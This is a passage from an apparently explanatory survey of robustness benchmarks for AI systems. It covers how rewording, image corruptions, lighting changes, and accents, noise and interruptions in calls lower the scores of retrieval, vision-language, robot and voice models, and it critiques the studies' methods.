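Rewording most often led to wrong answers on questions that needed several steps of reasoning or asked for two things at once. Rewriting these questions in the six tested styles changed a right answer to a wrong one in a little over 4% of cases, compared with 1.6% for simple questions.

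### Searching larger collections

The median user in the EnronQA sample had only 273 emails, so even a mediocre search has a fair chance of placing the right one in the top five. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) instead searched Wikipedia and a large collection of web passages. They tested two retrievers, Contriever and ModernBERT Embed, with nine open language models from 2024. They used GPT-4o mini to make the questions less formal, harder to read or more polite, and used other programs to add typing errors or translate the questions into Afrikaans and back.

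All five changes lowered recall at 5. The average relative loss was 16.7% for Contriever and 13.3% for ModernBERT Embed. Round-trip translation caused the largest average loss, 19.6%, and politeness the smallest, 6.5%. The largest single loss was 40%, for Contriever on informal web queries, where recall fell from about 25% to 15%.

Retrieval seems to be the weaker stage in these systems. On PopQA, a set of questions about more and less famous people and things, rewording reduced the number of correct answers from the full systems by 22.5% on average, but by only 10.8% when the same language models answered from memory. The right passages were usually still in the list but ranked lower. With typing errors, Contriever's relative loss was 22% among the top five passages but 12% among the top hundred. Re-sorting the retrieved passages with a second program therefore helped reworded questions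 more than original ones, though it did not eliminate the difference.

Some of these figures overstate the effect of style. One informal rewrite turns "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" into "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" The informal versions were about 14 tokens longer on average, and there was no control rewrite to separate the effect of informality from that of the extra words. Translation also damaged names, which retrievers depend on heavily. For example, the ship HMS Blankney became "HMS Blankey". When Chen and colleagues protected such details, casual wording lowered SPLADE's score by only 1 point.

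The measured losses also depend on how answers are graded. For the largest Qwen model, informal wording lowered the score on web queries by 21% when a program looked for the exact answer text, but by 4% when GPT-5 mini judged the answers. Translation caused large losses under both methods.

### Omitted actions and wrong actions

An agent can fail by doing something wrong, such as emailing the wrong person, or by leaving the work undone. The success rate counts both the same way. To separate them on ToolTalk, Chen and colleagues measured the share of required calls that the agent made and the share of its calls that were incorrect. With gpt-5.6-terra, the share of required calls made fell by 11.3 points under indirect wording and 10.3 under formal wording, while the share of incorrect calls did not change significantly under either.

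On WorkBench, formal wording raised the share of tasks in which the agent called no tool from 0.4% to 12.2%, an increase almost the same size as the drop in accuracy. Under indirect wording this share rose only to 1.5%, so when the agent failed, it had usually started the task but not finished it correctly.

At baseline, the agent failed 9.3% of the tasks and left an unwanted change in the databases in 8.9%, so nearly all of its failures were wrong actions. Under formal wording, it failed 21.5% of the tasks but left an unwanted change in only 4.8%. The extra failures under both formal and indirect wording were almost entirely unfinished work. Subtracting the published rate of unwanted changes from the failure rate shows that failures without an unwanted change rose from 0.4% of all tasks at baseline to 16.7% under formal wording and 13.7% under indirect wording.

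The match between the agent's calls and the expected ones is a less useful measure. It fell most under casual wording, by almost 15 points, although accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. The agent presumably reached the right result through different calls, which WorkBench allows.

Unfinished work is usually easier to repair than an email to the wrong person, if the user notices it. The score may also overstate how serious it is. Each WorkBench task consists of a single message, so an agent that replies "Shall I forward it now?" fails, although a real user could say yes. That reply is a natural answer to a polite question such as "Would you be able to forward this?" Developers who find a rise in omissions should read the agent's replies before deciding whether it has become too passive or just more careful.

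Chen and colleagues suggest that the loss depends on how openly a request names the action. On WorkBench, the original request's main verb was still the main verb in 4.7% of the indirect variants and 15.5% of the formal ones, compared with 26% to 31% of the controls. Formal requests usually keep the verb but often move it into a subordinate clause, as in "I wanted to check whether you could forward…". This cannot be the whole explanation, because the verbose variants kept the main verb in only 14.4% of cases, yet the loss was just 1.9 points.

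### Comparing the three models

The model with the highest baseline also had the most significant losses. Across EnronQA and ToolTalk, each model was tested in 20 comparisons, 12 for style and 8 for dialect. The averages below, in points, are calculated from the published drops.

| | gpt-5.6-terra | gpt-5.4-mini | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnronQA baseline | 92.8 | 91.2 | 90.2 |
| EnronQA, average drop over six styles | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
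| ToolTalk baseline | 52.7 | 37.3 | 39.3 |
| ToolTalk, average drop over six styles | 10.5 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| ToolTalk, average drop over four varieties | 7.6 | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Significant losses out of 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |

Indirect wording lowered the score of every model on both benchmarks, significantly in five of the six cases. This is the study's best evidence that an effect is not limited to one model.

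However, counting statistically significant losses is a poor way to rank the models. By that count, gpt-5.4-mini is more robust than gpt-5.6-terra, but gpt-5.4-mini has a much larger average drop for the English varieties on ToolTalk, and it started from a lower score. With only 50 conversations, chance partly determines whether a drop of 7 to 11 points is statistically significant.

Kimi-K2.6 looks steadier than gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5.6-terra by every measure in the table. A low baseline doesn't explain this, since gpt-5.4-mini started even lower on ToolTalk and lost far more. But on EnronQA, Kimi's advantage depends on the retriever. None of the six styles significantly lowered its accuracy with SPLADE, but five did with BM25, compared with one for gpt-5.6-terra. The team did not directly compare the models' drops on the same items, which would be necessary to establish that one model is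 more robust than another. A buyer should test the model with the retriever it will use.

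## Blur, compression, lighting and other changes to images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a standard test of how well image classifiers handle corruptions. A *corruption* is a non-malicious degradation of an image or recording, such as blur, compression or noise. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions at five strengths each, or 75 conditions, to the test pictures of ImageNet, a large set of photographs that a classifier sorts into categories. Developers should not train on any of these conditions, because the test measures how a classifier copes with unfamiliar damage.

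An early version of the work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), defines the score. For each corruption, the tester adds up the classifier's error rates at the five strengths and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a classifier from 2012:

corruption error = sum of the model's five error rates / sum of AlexNet's five error rates

The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of the 15 results. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. Suppose a new classifier has error rates of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% in increasingly thick fog, and AlexNet has 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%. The sums are 250 and 395, so the corruption error for fog is 250/395, or 63%.

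This score mixes robustness with general accuracy, so a second formula, the relative corruption error, subtracts each classifier's error rate on clean pictures from every term. If the new classifier gets 10% of clean pictures wrong and AlexNet 45%, the result is (250 − 50)/(395 − 225), or 118%. The new classifier makes far fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet, but fog raises its error rate by more. Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible changes in relative robustness between AlexNet and the later ResNet classifiers, so the newer models' advantage on damaged pictures came mostly from better general accuracy.

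### VLM-RobustBench

The effect of image damage is harder to measure in vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture, because they can sometimes guess the answer from the question alone. To account for this, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) also tests models on every question without its picture.

Their March 2026 test alters images in 49 ways. Of these, 42 come in mild, medium and strong versions, and seven, such as mirroring the picture, are either on or off, which makes 133 conditions in total. The team ran them on 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The main results come from the nine models that answered directly. The other two reasoned first. The questions are sampled from MMBench, which mostly tests whether a model can see what is in a picture, and MMMU-Pro, which has expert-level exam questions with ten options each. The team did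 not change the wording of the questions.

The table gives the results for the nine models, in percent and percentage points. The scores without an image follow from the published differences.

| Model | MMBench baseline | Without image | Worst-case drop | MMMU-Pro baseline | Without image | Worst-case drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 40.2 | 26.3 | 31.5 | 24.4 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 42.0 | 30.2 | 35.2 | 23.8 | 9.0 |
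| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 43.0 | 29.4 | 40.7 | 23.7 | 14.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 41.4 | 30.5 | 37.3 | 25.0 | 11.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 38.3 | 31.7 | 41.0 | 26.8 | 12.3 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 42.1 | 29.4 | 42.0 | 26.9 | 9.6 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 44.9 | 33.1 | 31.8 | 19.8 | 5.6 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 40.0 | 33.9 | 31.2 | 23.8 | 5.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 41.2 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 22.2 | 9.9 |

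On MMBench, the picture is worth 46.7 points on average. On MMMU-Pro it is worth only 11.9, so even total blindness would cost a model little there. Saxena and colleagues put the two benchmarks on a common scale with their own version of a *relative corruption error*, which is unrelated to the ImageNet-C formula of the same name:

relative corruption error = drop / (baseline − score without image) × 100%

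At 100%, a model does no better with the damaged picture than with no picture. The strongest enlargement reached 65.6% on MMBench, averaged over the models. On MMMU-Pro, strong elastic distortion, which warps a picture as if it were printed on rubber, lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score by 7.4 points, while removing the picture lowered it by 7.1. Saxena and colleagues call such cases truly adversarial corruptions, but the difference here is a single question.

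They also calculated an mCE with Gemma-3-12B instead of AlexNet as the baseline. Qwen3-VL-30B had the best score on MMBench, 62.9%. Its error rate on clean images is 9.3%, which is 63% of Gemma's 14.7%. The corruptions therefore hardly changed the comparison, and this mCE adds almost no information about robustness beyond what the clean scores show.

Most of the 133 conditions did little harm. Depending on the model, 64% to 91% of the mild alterations lowered the MMBench score by at most one point, and only 5 to 13 conditions lowered it by more than a tenth of the baseline. Enlarging the image sixfold did the most harm to all nine models. The next table shows average drops on MMBench for two model families.

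| Alteration | Qwen3-VL, mild | Qwen3-VL, strong | InternVL3.5, mild | InternVL3.5, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement | 2.3 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 13.0 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

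Glass blur imitates a view through frosted glass by blurring the picture and shuffling nearby pixels. In its mild form, it lowered the nine models' accuracy by 8.1 points on average. Reducing a picture to a tenth of its brightness lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. A separate breakdown lists a 4.0-point loss from this darkening for the Qwen models, but that figure is probably a mistake, because darkening turned only about 3.1% of their answers from right to wrong and the net loss cannot be larger than that.

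### Why distortion may hurt more than noise

Saxena and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these models cut a picture into patches. Darkening or compressing a picture leaves every edge where it was, so each patch still looks roughly like those in the training data. Warping or shuffling moves edges within and between patches, and enlarging a picture changes how much of an object fits into each patch. Nine of the 49 alterations change geometry or resolution, and these account for about two thirds of the drops of more than ten points on MMBench.

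This explanation is plausible but untested. Inverting the colours of a picture moves no edges, yet it lowered the score by 10.1 points. Strong shot noise, the random speckle of a sensor that receives too little light, lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points. Researchers could test the explanation by training otherwise identical models with different patch sizes and comparing how far their scores fall.

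The largest drop may also be due to cropping. The published settings give enlargement factors of 1.5, 3 and 6, but not what the program does with the enlarged picture. If it crops the picture back to the original size, most of the content is lost and many questions can't be answered. If it keeps the whole picture, a 30-point loss is surprising, since *ResVision* found that a fourfold enlargement helped a model count the stripes on a shoe. Kang and colleagues had people answer the questions from the altered pictures in their test of combined corruptions, but Saxena and colleagues do not report doing so, so it is unclear how much of the loss is due to the models.

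Their claim that a mild alteration can hurt more than a strong one depends on where they set the levels. "Strong" JPEG compression means a quality setting of 20, at which people can usually still recognize most pictures. "Mild" glass blur already shuffles pixels, and the amount of blur is the only listed setting that increases with strength. Heavier blur may smooth over the grain that shuffling leaves behind, which would explain why strong glass blur does less damage than mild.

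Comparing the levels of a single alteration avoids this problem. On MMBench, 30% of the alterations did not become steadily more harmful as they got stronger, compared with 56% on MMMU-Pro. Much of the 56% is probably noise, because about three fifths of the drops on MMMU-Pro are a point or less, and three results in random order would be out of the expected order five times out of six.

### Alterations that change the right answer

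Some of the 49 alterations are not input variations at all. If a cup stands to the left of a plate, it stands to the right of it in a mirrored picture, and a model that answers "right" has seen correctly. Mirroring also reverses any text. Inverting the colours turns a white van black, and swapping the colour channels can turn a red one blue. The average drops on MMBench were:

| Alteration | Drop |
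|---|---|
| Upside-down flip | 10.3 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 |
| Left-right flip | 6.9 |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.2 |
| Black and white | 3.2 |

Saxena and colleagues describe the first two as catastrophic failures from trivial changes. Some of these failures are real, because a dog is still a dog upside down. But the answer key stayed the same for questions about position and colour, so each drop mixes the model's errors with errors in the key, in unknown proportions. The key errors do not affect the worst-case drops on MMBench, because the sixfold enlargement lowered every model's score more. They do affect the count of severe conditions, which is only five out of 133 for the steadiest models and may include an invalid flip or inversion.

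*PARC*, a framework for testing 22 older vision-language models, separates reformulations, which should leave the answer the same, from changes meant to reverse it. Reformulations include changes in lighting, blur and rotation. To reverse the answer to a question about which of two animals has longer fur, the testers replace the longer-haired animal with one whose fur is shorter than the other's. A model that keeps its original answer is then wrong. Testers can treat flips in the same way, by correcting the answer key for questions about left and right but not for questions about what an object is. Rotation needs the same treatment if a question asks what is above or below something.

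### Whether the smallest drops exceed chance

The two Molmo2 models have the smallest worst-case drops on MMMU-Pro, at 5.6 points each. The largest of many noisy drops overstates the true loss, so these figures should be compared with the largest drop that chance alone would produce over 133 conditions.

The number of questions is unclear. Saxena and colleagues state that they used 532, which would make each question worth 0.19 points. But the published drops go up in steps of about 0.31 points, which fits roughly 324 scored questions.

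On average, an alteration changed about 4.8% of a Molmo2 model's results, counting both directions. If changes were equally likely to help and to hurt, the standard error of a drop on 324 questions would be

√(0.048 / 324) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 points

The largest of 133 independent drops would average about 2.6 standard errors, or 3.2 points, and about 2.5 points with 532 questions. The observed drop of 5.6 points is clearly larger than both.

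For a single model, though, the evidence is less certain than this suggests, because strong alterations change more answers than the average alteration does, which makes the results noisier. A drop of 5.6 points is a net loss of 18 correct answers. If 20 answers changed from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.0001, which passes the Bonferroni limit of 0.0004 for 133 tests. If 27 changed from right to wrong and 9 from wrong to right, the p-value is 0.004, which fails it. The published results for MMMU-Pro do not report how many answers changed in each direction.

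Agreement between the models is better evidence. The sixfold enlargement lowered the MMMU-Pro scores of all nine models, by 5.6 to 12.7 points. Losses this large would be very unlikely to occur in all nine by chance, so the effect is almost certainly real, whatever its cause.

Molmo2 is not necessarily the most robust family, because Molmo2-8B gains only 7.4 points from the pictures in MMMU-Pro, and the enlargement removed three quarters of that gain. A model that makes better use of pictures can lose more points when they are damaged, as happens with the two models that reason before answering. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 35.2% when it answers directly, with a worst-case drop of 9.0 points, while its reasoning version scores 50.0% and loses up to 23.1 points.

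### Answers that stay right with less support

Accuracy depends only on which option a model chose. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) also examines the probability the model gave each option. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% on a clean picture and 55% on a blurred one. It is right both times, but a little more blur might lead it to choose a wrong answer.

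To measure this, they compare the model's confidence with its correctness:

gap = |correctness − probability of the chosen answer|

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.45. Their Robustness Alignment Score is the amount by which the gap shrinks, here −0.35. It subtracts a further penalty if the model becomes more certain while its gap grows, as when it settles firmly on a wrong answer, or less certain while its gap shrinks.

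The test set, BENCH-C, contains 849 multiple-choice questions with 19 corruptions at five strengths. The team chose them from 4,000 candidates, keeping questions on which three small models changed their answers as the corruption grew. The failure rates are therefore higher than on ordinary questions and cannot serve as a forecast. For 13 open models from 2025 or earlier, the results were:

| Clean picture | Corrupted picture | Share of cases | Average change in gap |
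|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% | +0.02 |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% | +0.68 |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% | −0.52 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% | −0.01 |

Sui and colleagues stress that a model's support for an answer can fall even when the answer doesn't change. The table shows this effect, but it is small. When an answer stays right, the change in the gap equals the fall in the answer's probability, which averaged only 1.9 percentage points. Most of the damage is in answers that turned wrong, which accuracy also detects. The average may still hide individual answers that nearly turned wrong, and a developer with access to the probabilities could look for those.

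The table also helps to explain why a mild corruption sometimes seems to improve a model. Corruption turned 23% of the right answers wrong, but it also turned 10% of the wrong answers right. Accuracy rises if a mild corruption fixes more answers than it spoils. Nearly half of the answers on clean images were wrong, so there were many that corruption could fix by chance.

Sui and colleagues found that stronger corruption further raised scores on questions a model had originally answered wrong and further lowered them on questions it had answered right. If slight blur helped by removing distracting detail, the gains should instead shrink as the blur gets stronger. They interpret the gains as instability. That fits a model that can no longer make out the picture and starts to guess, because a guess sometimes replaces a wrong answer with the right one. In VLM-RobustBench, mild brightness changes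 and mild noise raised MMBench scores by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, or one or two questions per model.

In BENCH-C, Falcon2's accuracy fell the least, by 4.0 points, but its baseline was only 44.1%. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell the most, by 11.5 points from 66.7%, but it still answered far more questions correctly on the damaged images than Falcon2 did.

### Closed and compressed models

Almost all of this evidence comes from open models. Sui and colleagues tested two closed models on 100 of their questions. Averaged over all corruptions and strengths, GPT-4o's score fell from 68.0% to 60.4% and Qwen3-VL-Plus's from 67.9% to 59.5%. These losses are similar to those of the better open models. Both closed models date from 2025 or earlier, and no comparable results seem to exist for the leading closed models of late 2026. The closest are Kang and colleagues' results for two Gemini models.

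Models on phones and robots are often compressed versions of larger ones. A common method is *quantisation*, which stores each of the model's numbers in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 pictures and reported that the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 3 points while the 16-bit version lost none.

The way the pictures were selected explains this difference at least as well as quantisation does. Erol used only pictures that the 4-bit version had got right, so its score started at 100% and could only fall. The 16-bit version started at 97%, and both versions scored 97% on the blurred pictures. Even without this selection problem, three changed answers would not be statistically significant. The question matters to anyone who puts a small model into a product, but answering it would take several hundred pictures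 chosen without regard to whether the models got them right.

### Why a dark picture is not a dark room

A brightness filter multiplies every pixel by the same number, which shrinks the noise along with the signal, so the outlines of objects stay clear relative to their surroundings. In a dark room, the camera collects less light, so noise is larger relative to the signal. The number of photons that reach a pixel fluctuates by about its square root, so a pixel that receives 10,000 photons varies by 1% and one that receives 100 varies by 10%. The camera then amplifies the picture, including the noise, or keeps the shutter open longer, which blurs anything that moves. Lamps and windows also cause shadows and glare in parts of the scene, which a uniform filter does not imitate.

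In VLM-RobustBench, strong darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points, while strong shot noise lowered them by 5 to 13, depending on the model family. A real photograph taken in a dark room can be both dark and noisy, so a test that only darkens images would miss the more harmful problem. Darkening is also an odd way to test a phone app, because phones brighten dim scenes automatically, so their users are more likely to send a noisy or blurred picture than an almost black one.

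*DarkQA* (2025) simulates darkness more faithfully by reducing the light in the raw sensor data and adding sensor noise before converting the data into a picture. It also compares the results with pairs of real photographs. The vision-language models it tested got consistently worse as the light fell. Software that brightens dark pictures helped at some light levels, but not reliably.

*SynDORBench* (2026) compares day and night versions of artificial scenes using the F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, with 1 being perfect. Many models reached 0.8 by day, but none did at night. Simulated night vision restored some of the lost performance. Two of the smallest models, from the Gemma 3 family, were the best overall, but some mid-sized models overtook them at night. Daytime results could therefore lead to the wrong choice of model for a night-time camera.

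### Robots under changed light

Controlling a robot is a harder test than answering questions about pictures, because the robot must locate objects to within a centimetre or so, and an early mistake affects every later movement. The programs that control robots are called *policies*. Some are *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements.

Tests that change only the light have given very different results. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a real robot arm works inside a lit box. When the testers switched off the box's lamps and left only the room lighting, a policy called ACT went from folding a towel in 9 of 15 attempts (60%) to 1 of 15 (7%), a drop that is unlikely to be chance. The vision-language-action model π0.5 was less affected but still did worse on all three tasks without the lamps.

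In *RoboLab* (2026), robot policies tested in simulation succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts at two basic tasks under moving shadows, warmer and colder light, and 500-fold changes in brightness.

*Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (Cowling, 2026) offers a possible reason for such contradictions. Cowling trained four policies, including ACT and π0.5, to put a green ball in a basket, and ran each ten times in normal light and ten times in dim light. The light at the table fell from 519 to 45 lux, roughly from a bright office to a dim living room. The robot succeeded in 20 of 40 runs in normal light and 19 of 40 in dim light.

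However, both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically, and the pictures recorded in dim light were only 3% darker on the front camera and 19% darker on the wrist camera. The pictures taken in normal light differed more in colour from the training pictures than the dim ones did. Cowling therefore does not claim that the policies are robust to dark images. His test was also small, and the confidence interval for the change in success runs from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 19. The two light levels were also tested on different days.

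Most simulators change the image directly, without a camera that compensates for the lighting. Cowling suggests that this may be partly why simulations and tests on real robots give different results for how much lighting matters. Real lighting changes can still have a severe effect, since ACT's performance collapsed in VLA-REPLICA. ACT lost only one success in ten in Cowling's test, so the difference between the two ACT results must come from the task, the camera or the kind of light, not from the type of policy alone.

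The colour of the light matters as well as its strength. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) reports that coloured lamps did the most harm in tasks where a robot had to find and grasp particular blocks, because the blocks looked different. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) tested shadows by adding a bulb in front of the robot, and separately tested dimming by turning down the usual lights. Its method had the highest success rate in both conditions. A competing method kept a larger share of its performance in some tests, but it started from a much lower level.

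Robots can also be sensitive to blur that would barely affect a model answering questions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, tested the vision-language-action model GR00T N1.5 on four simulated kitchen tasks. They ran 80 pairs of attempts per condition, with the same starting position and random seed in each pair. The mildest blur lowered the success rate by 18.8 points. Turning the outside camera by up to six degrees lowered it by the same amount, but fewer of the failures came at the first step. Among pairs in which the robot succeeded only with clean images, it failed to complete the first step in 36% of cases with blur and 19% with the turned camera. Their test also dims the simulated light to 80%, 60% and 40% of its normal level, with the same pairing.

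To measure the policy itself in a test on a real robot, Cowling recommends locking the camera's exposure at the setting used in training. A company that wants to know whether its product works in a dim warehouse should leave automatic exposure on, since the customer's robot will have it too. In both cases, the tester should record the camera settings and compare the pictures with the training data, because a light meter measures only the light in the room and not how bright the pictures are.

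## Accents, noise and interruptions in speech

Speech can lose information in the room, in the microphone and on the telephone line before it reaches a model. Testers usually imitate this damage by altering clean recordings with software, so that the words and the speaker stay the same.

The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

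At 20 decibels (dB), the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. At 10 dB it has ten times the power, and at 0 dB the two are equal. At −5 dB, the noise is about three times as powerful as the speech.

*Reverberation* occurs because speech reaches the microphone directly and then again, later and more quietly, after bouncing off walls and furniture. The reflections smear each sound into the next. To imitate a room, a program uses the room's *impulse response*, a recording of how a single sharp click dies away there. The program adds delayed, weaker copies of the speech in the same pattern.

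The common telephone compression standard G.711 takes 8,000 samples a second, so it keeps only frequencies below 4,000 hertz. Much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies above that limit, which is one reason people say "S for sugar" when they spell a name over the phone.

Internet calls travel in small packets, and a congested network often loses several in a row. The Gilbert–Elliott model simulates this by switching at random between a good state with no losses and a bad state with frequent losses. If the bad state loses 20% of packets and the average loss is 2%, the connection is in the bad state a tenth of the time.

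### Counting word errors

*Word error rate* is the standard measure for speech recognisers, the programs that turn speech into text:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

Suppose a caller says "please move my flight from the fifteenth to the ninth of June" and the recogniser transcribes it as "please move my flight from the fiftieth to ninth of of June". One word is wrong, one is missing and one is extra. The caller said 12 words, so the word error rate is 3/12, or 25%.

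Word error rate treats all words as equally important. Suppose a user says "please move my flight from the fifteenth to the ninth of June". The transcript "move flight from fifteenth to ninth of June" has an error rate of 33%, but an assistant could act on it correctly. If the transcript only changes "fifteenth" to "fifth", the rate is 8%, but the assistant would look for the wrong flight. *EVA-Bench* therefore also measures the share of names, dates and codes that are transcribed correctly. Across the seven systems it tested that transcribe speech first, this share had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of tasks completed.

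Researchers have long used word error rate to compare groups of speakers. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), a well-known example, documented gaps between racial groups. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) point out in *Speech Robust Bench* that recognisers with similar overall error rates for two groups may still perform unequally for them under particular conditions. The recognisers they tested made more errors for women on some collections of recordings and more for men on others.

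Speech Robust Bench applies 114 disturbances, including street noise, reverberation, altered speed and deliberate attacks. Its basic measure is the increase in word error rate over clean speech. To average over easy and hard conditions, Shah and colleagues divide this increase by a measure of difficulty:

normalised increase = increase in word error rate / estimated loss of sound quality

The difficulty estimate comes from programs that predict how listeners would rate a recording. Each increase is divided by this estimate, so an increase of 10 points at a difficulty of 25 counts as much as an increase of 30 points at a difficulty of 75. ImageNet-C also adjusts for difficulty, dividing by AlexNet's errors.

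Nvidia's speech recogniser Canary led a public leaderboard at the time but came fifth on Speech Robust Bench, while OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 was tenth on the leaderboard and first on the benchmark. Canary had a lower error rate on clean English, 6.0% against Whisper's 8.0%, but it was more sensitive to echo and to changes in speed and pitch.

On accented Spanish, Canary's word error rate rose by 205 points. Wrong and missing words together can't exceed the number of words spoken, so Canary must have added more than one extra word, on average, for every word spoken. The normalised increase was even larger, at 700, because Shah and colleagues had selected accented recordings with good sound quality, so this condition had a low difficulty score. The comparison is also unpaired, because the baseline came from audiobooks and the accented speech came from a separate collection with different speakers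 and sentences. The text and the microphone therefore changed along with the accent.

### Phone calls with simulated customers

A transcript may contain errors that make no difference to the caller, so newer tests measure whether callers get what they want. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three voice systems with calls from simulated customers. There were 278 tasks, with 114 in retail, 50 in air travel and 114 in telecoms. GPT-4.1 generated the customers' words, and a speech synthesiser spoke them. A system succeeded if it left the company's database in the correct state and gave the customer the required information.

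The systems were OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5, Google's gemini-live-2.5-flash-native-audio and xAI's grok-voice-agent, all released between December 2025 and February 2026. They process audio directly and can listen while they speak.

In the clean condition, customers had American accents, waited their turn and called from a silent place. In the realistic condition, most had foreign accents. Their calls had background noise at about 15 dB, with a sudden sound such as a dog barking or a car horn about once a minute. The line lost packets in bursts, and each loss removed 150 milliseconds of sound, enough to damage a letter in a spelled name. Customers also coughed, interrupted, murmured "mm-hmm" and spoke to other people in the room.

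The table gives the success rates in percent, first for clean and then for realistic calls.

| System | All tasks | Retail | Airline | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 31 → 26 | 45 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 20 → 18 |
| OpenAI | 49 → 35 | 71 → 45 | 48 → 40 | 28 → 21 |
| xAI | 51 → 38 | 48 → 39 | 46 → 36 | 58 → 40 |

Google's system lost the fewest points overall, but it also had the lowest baseline. In retail, where its baseline was higher, it lost a third of its successes, nearly as large a share as OpenAI's system lost.

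GPT-5 solved 85% of the same tasks in text. Ray and colleagues emphasise this gap, but it comes from differences in reasoning time as well as sound. GPT-5 could reason at length before replying, while a voice agent has to answer within a second or two. GPT-4.1, which does not reason first, solved 54% of the tasks in text, only 3 points more than xAI's system did on clean calls.

### Which part of a realistic call does the damage

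For the retail tasks, Ray and colleagues also added noise, accents and turn-taking one at a time. Noise includes lost packets and muffled speech, and turn-taking covers coughs, interruptions, murmurs and asides. The table shows the drop in points from the clean condition, and negative numbers are gains.

| Added to clean calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
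| Accents | 1 | 11 | 18 | 10 |
| Turn-taking | 11 | 14 | −4 | 7 |
| *Sum of the three* | *16* | *29* | *16* | *21* |
| All three together | 15 | 26 | 10 | 17 |

Accents lowered scores the most on average, but none of the three systems had a loss close to that average. The xAI system lost 18 points, while Google's lost only 1. A company with many foreign-accented callers would have good reason to avoid the xAI system, even though it had the highest overall score.

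These figures come from a single run of 114 tasks, so chance has a large influence on them. In EVA-Bench, more than half of the variation in task completion was between repeated attempts at the same scenario. If the same holds here, each drop has a standard error of about 5 points. The 18-point loss is clearly real, but the losses from noise and xAI's four-task gain from turn-taking could be due to chance.

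For every system, the combined drop is smaller than the sum of the separate drops, by 1, 3 and 6 points. These differences are even less certain than the drops themselves, because each calculation uses five scores and counts the clean score twice. The standard error is about 10 points, so the data are consistent with the separate drops adding up. Ray and colleagues suggest that noise and turn-taking partly compensated for the accents in xAI's case, but chance is at least as good an explanation. They ran the clean and realistic conditions twice. Over both runs, xAI's combined drop was 13 points rather than 10, and all three systems' combined drops were statistically significant.

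The accents were synthetic, and the voices differed in more than accent. The clean condition used two American voices, while the accent condition used five others: a man from Dhaka, a man from Senegal, a woman from Sichuan, a woman from Maharashtra and an American woman in her eighties. The instructions for the synthesiser made the man from Dhaka speak slowly and sound far away, and the man from Senegal sound hurried and annoyed. The 10-point average therefore also includes effects of age, pace, mood and sound quality. Ray and colleagues call their accent results indicative, not definitive.

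All calls, including the clean ones, went through telephone compression, so the test can't show how much compression lowers scores. The clean scores may underestimate performance in an app that sends full-quality audio. The drops in score for accented speech also apply only to phone-quality sound. Compression may make an unfamiliar accent harder to recognise, and measuring that interaction would require uncompressed calls with and without the accents.

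Interruptions and stray sounds caused a different problem in each system. OpenAI's system responded to nearly everything, correctly ignoring only 6% of coughs, murmurs and asides on average. In realistic calls, Google's system left 19% of the customer's turns unanswered, compared with 4% in clean calls, and xAI's started speaking before the customer had finished in 84% of turns, compared with 44%.

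Misheard words explain only part of the extra failures. Two reviewers examined 48 failed calls on retail tasks that most of the systems had completed in clean conditions but not in realistic ones. In 43 of these calls, the agent made the first critical error. Sixteen of these errors were in transcription and 16 were in reasoning, such as cancelling the wrong item. In six, the agent made something up. Agents most often got stuck when identifying the customer, because they got names and email addresses wrong even when the customer spelled them out.

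### Systems that transcribe first

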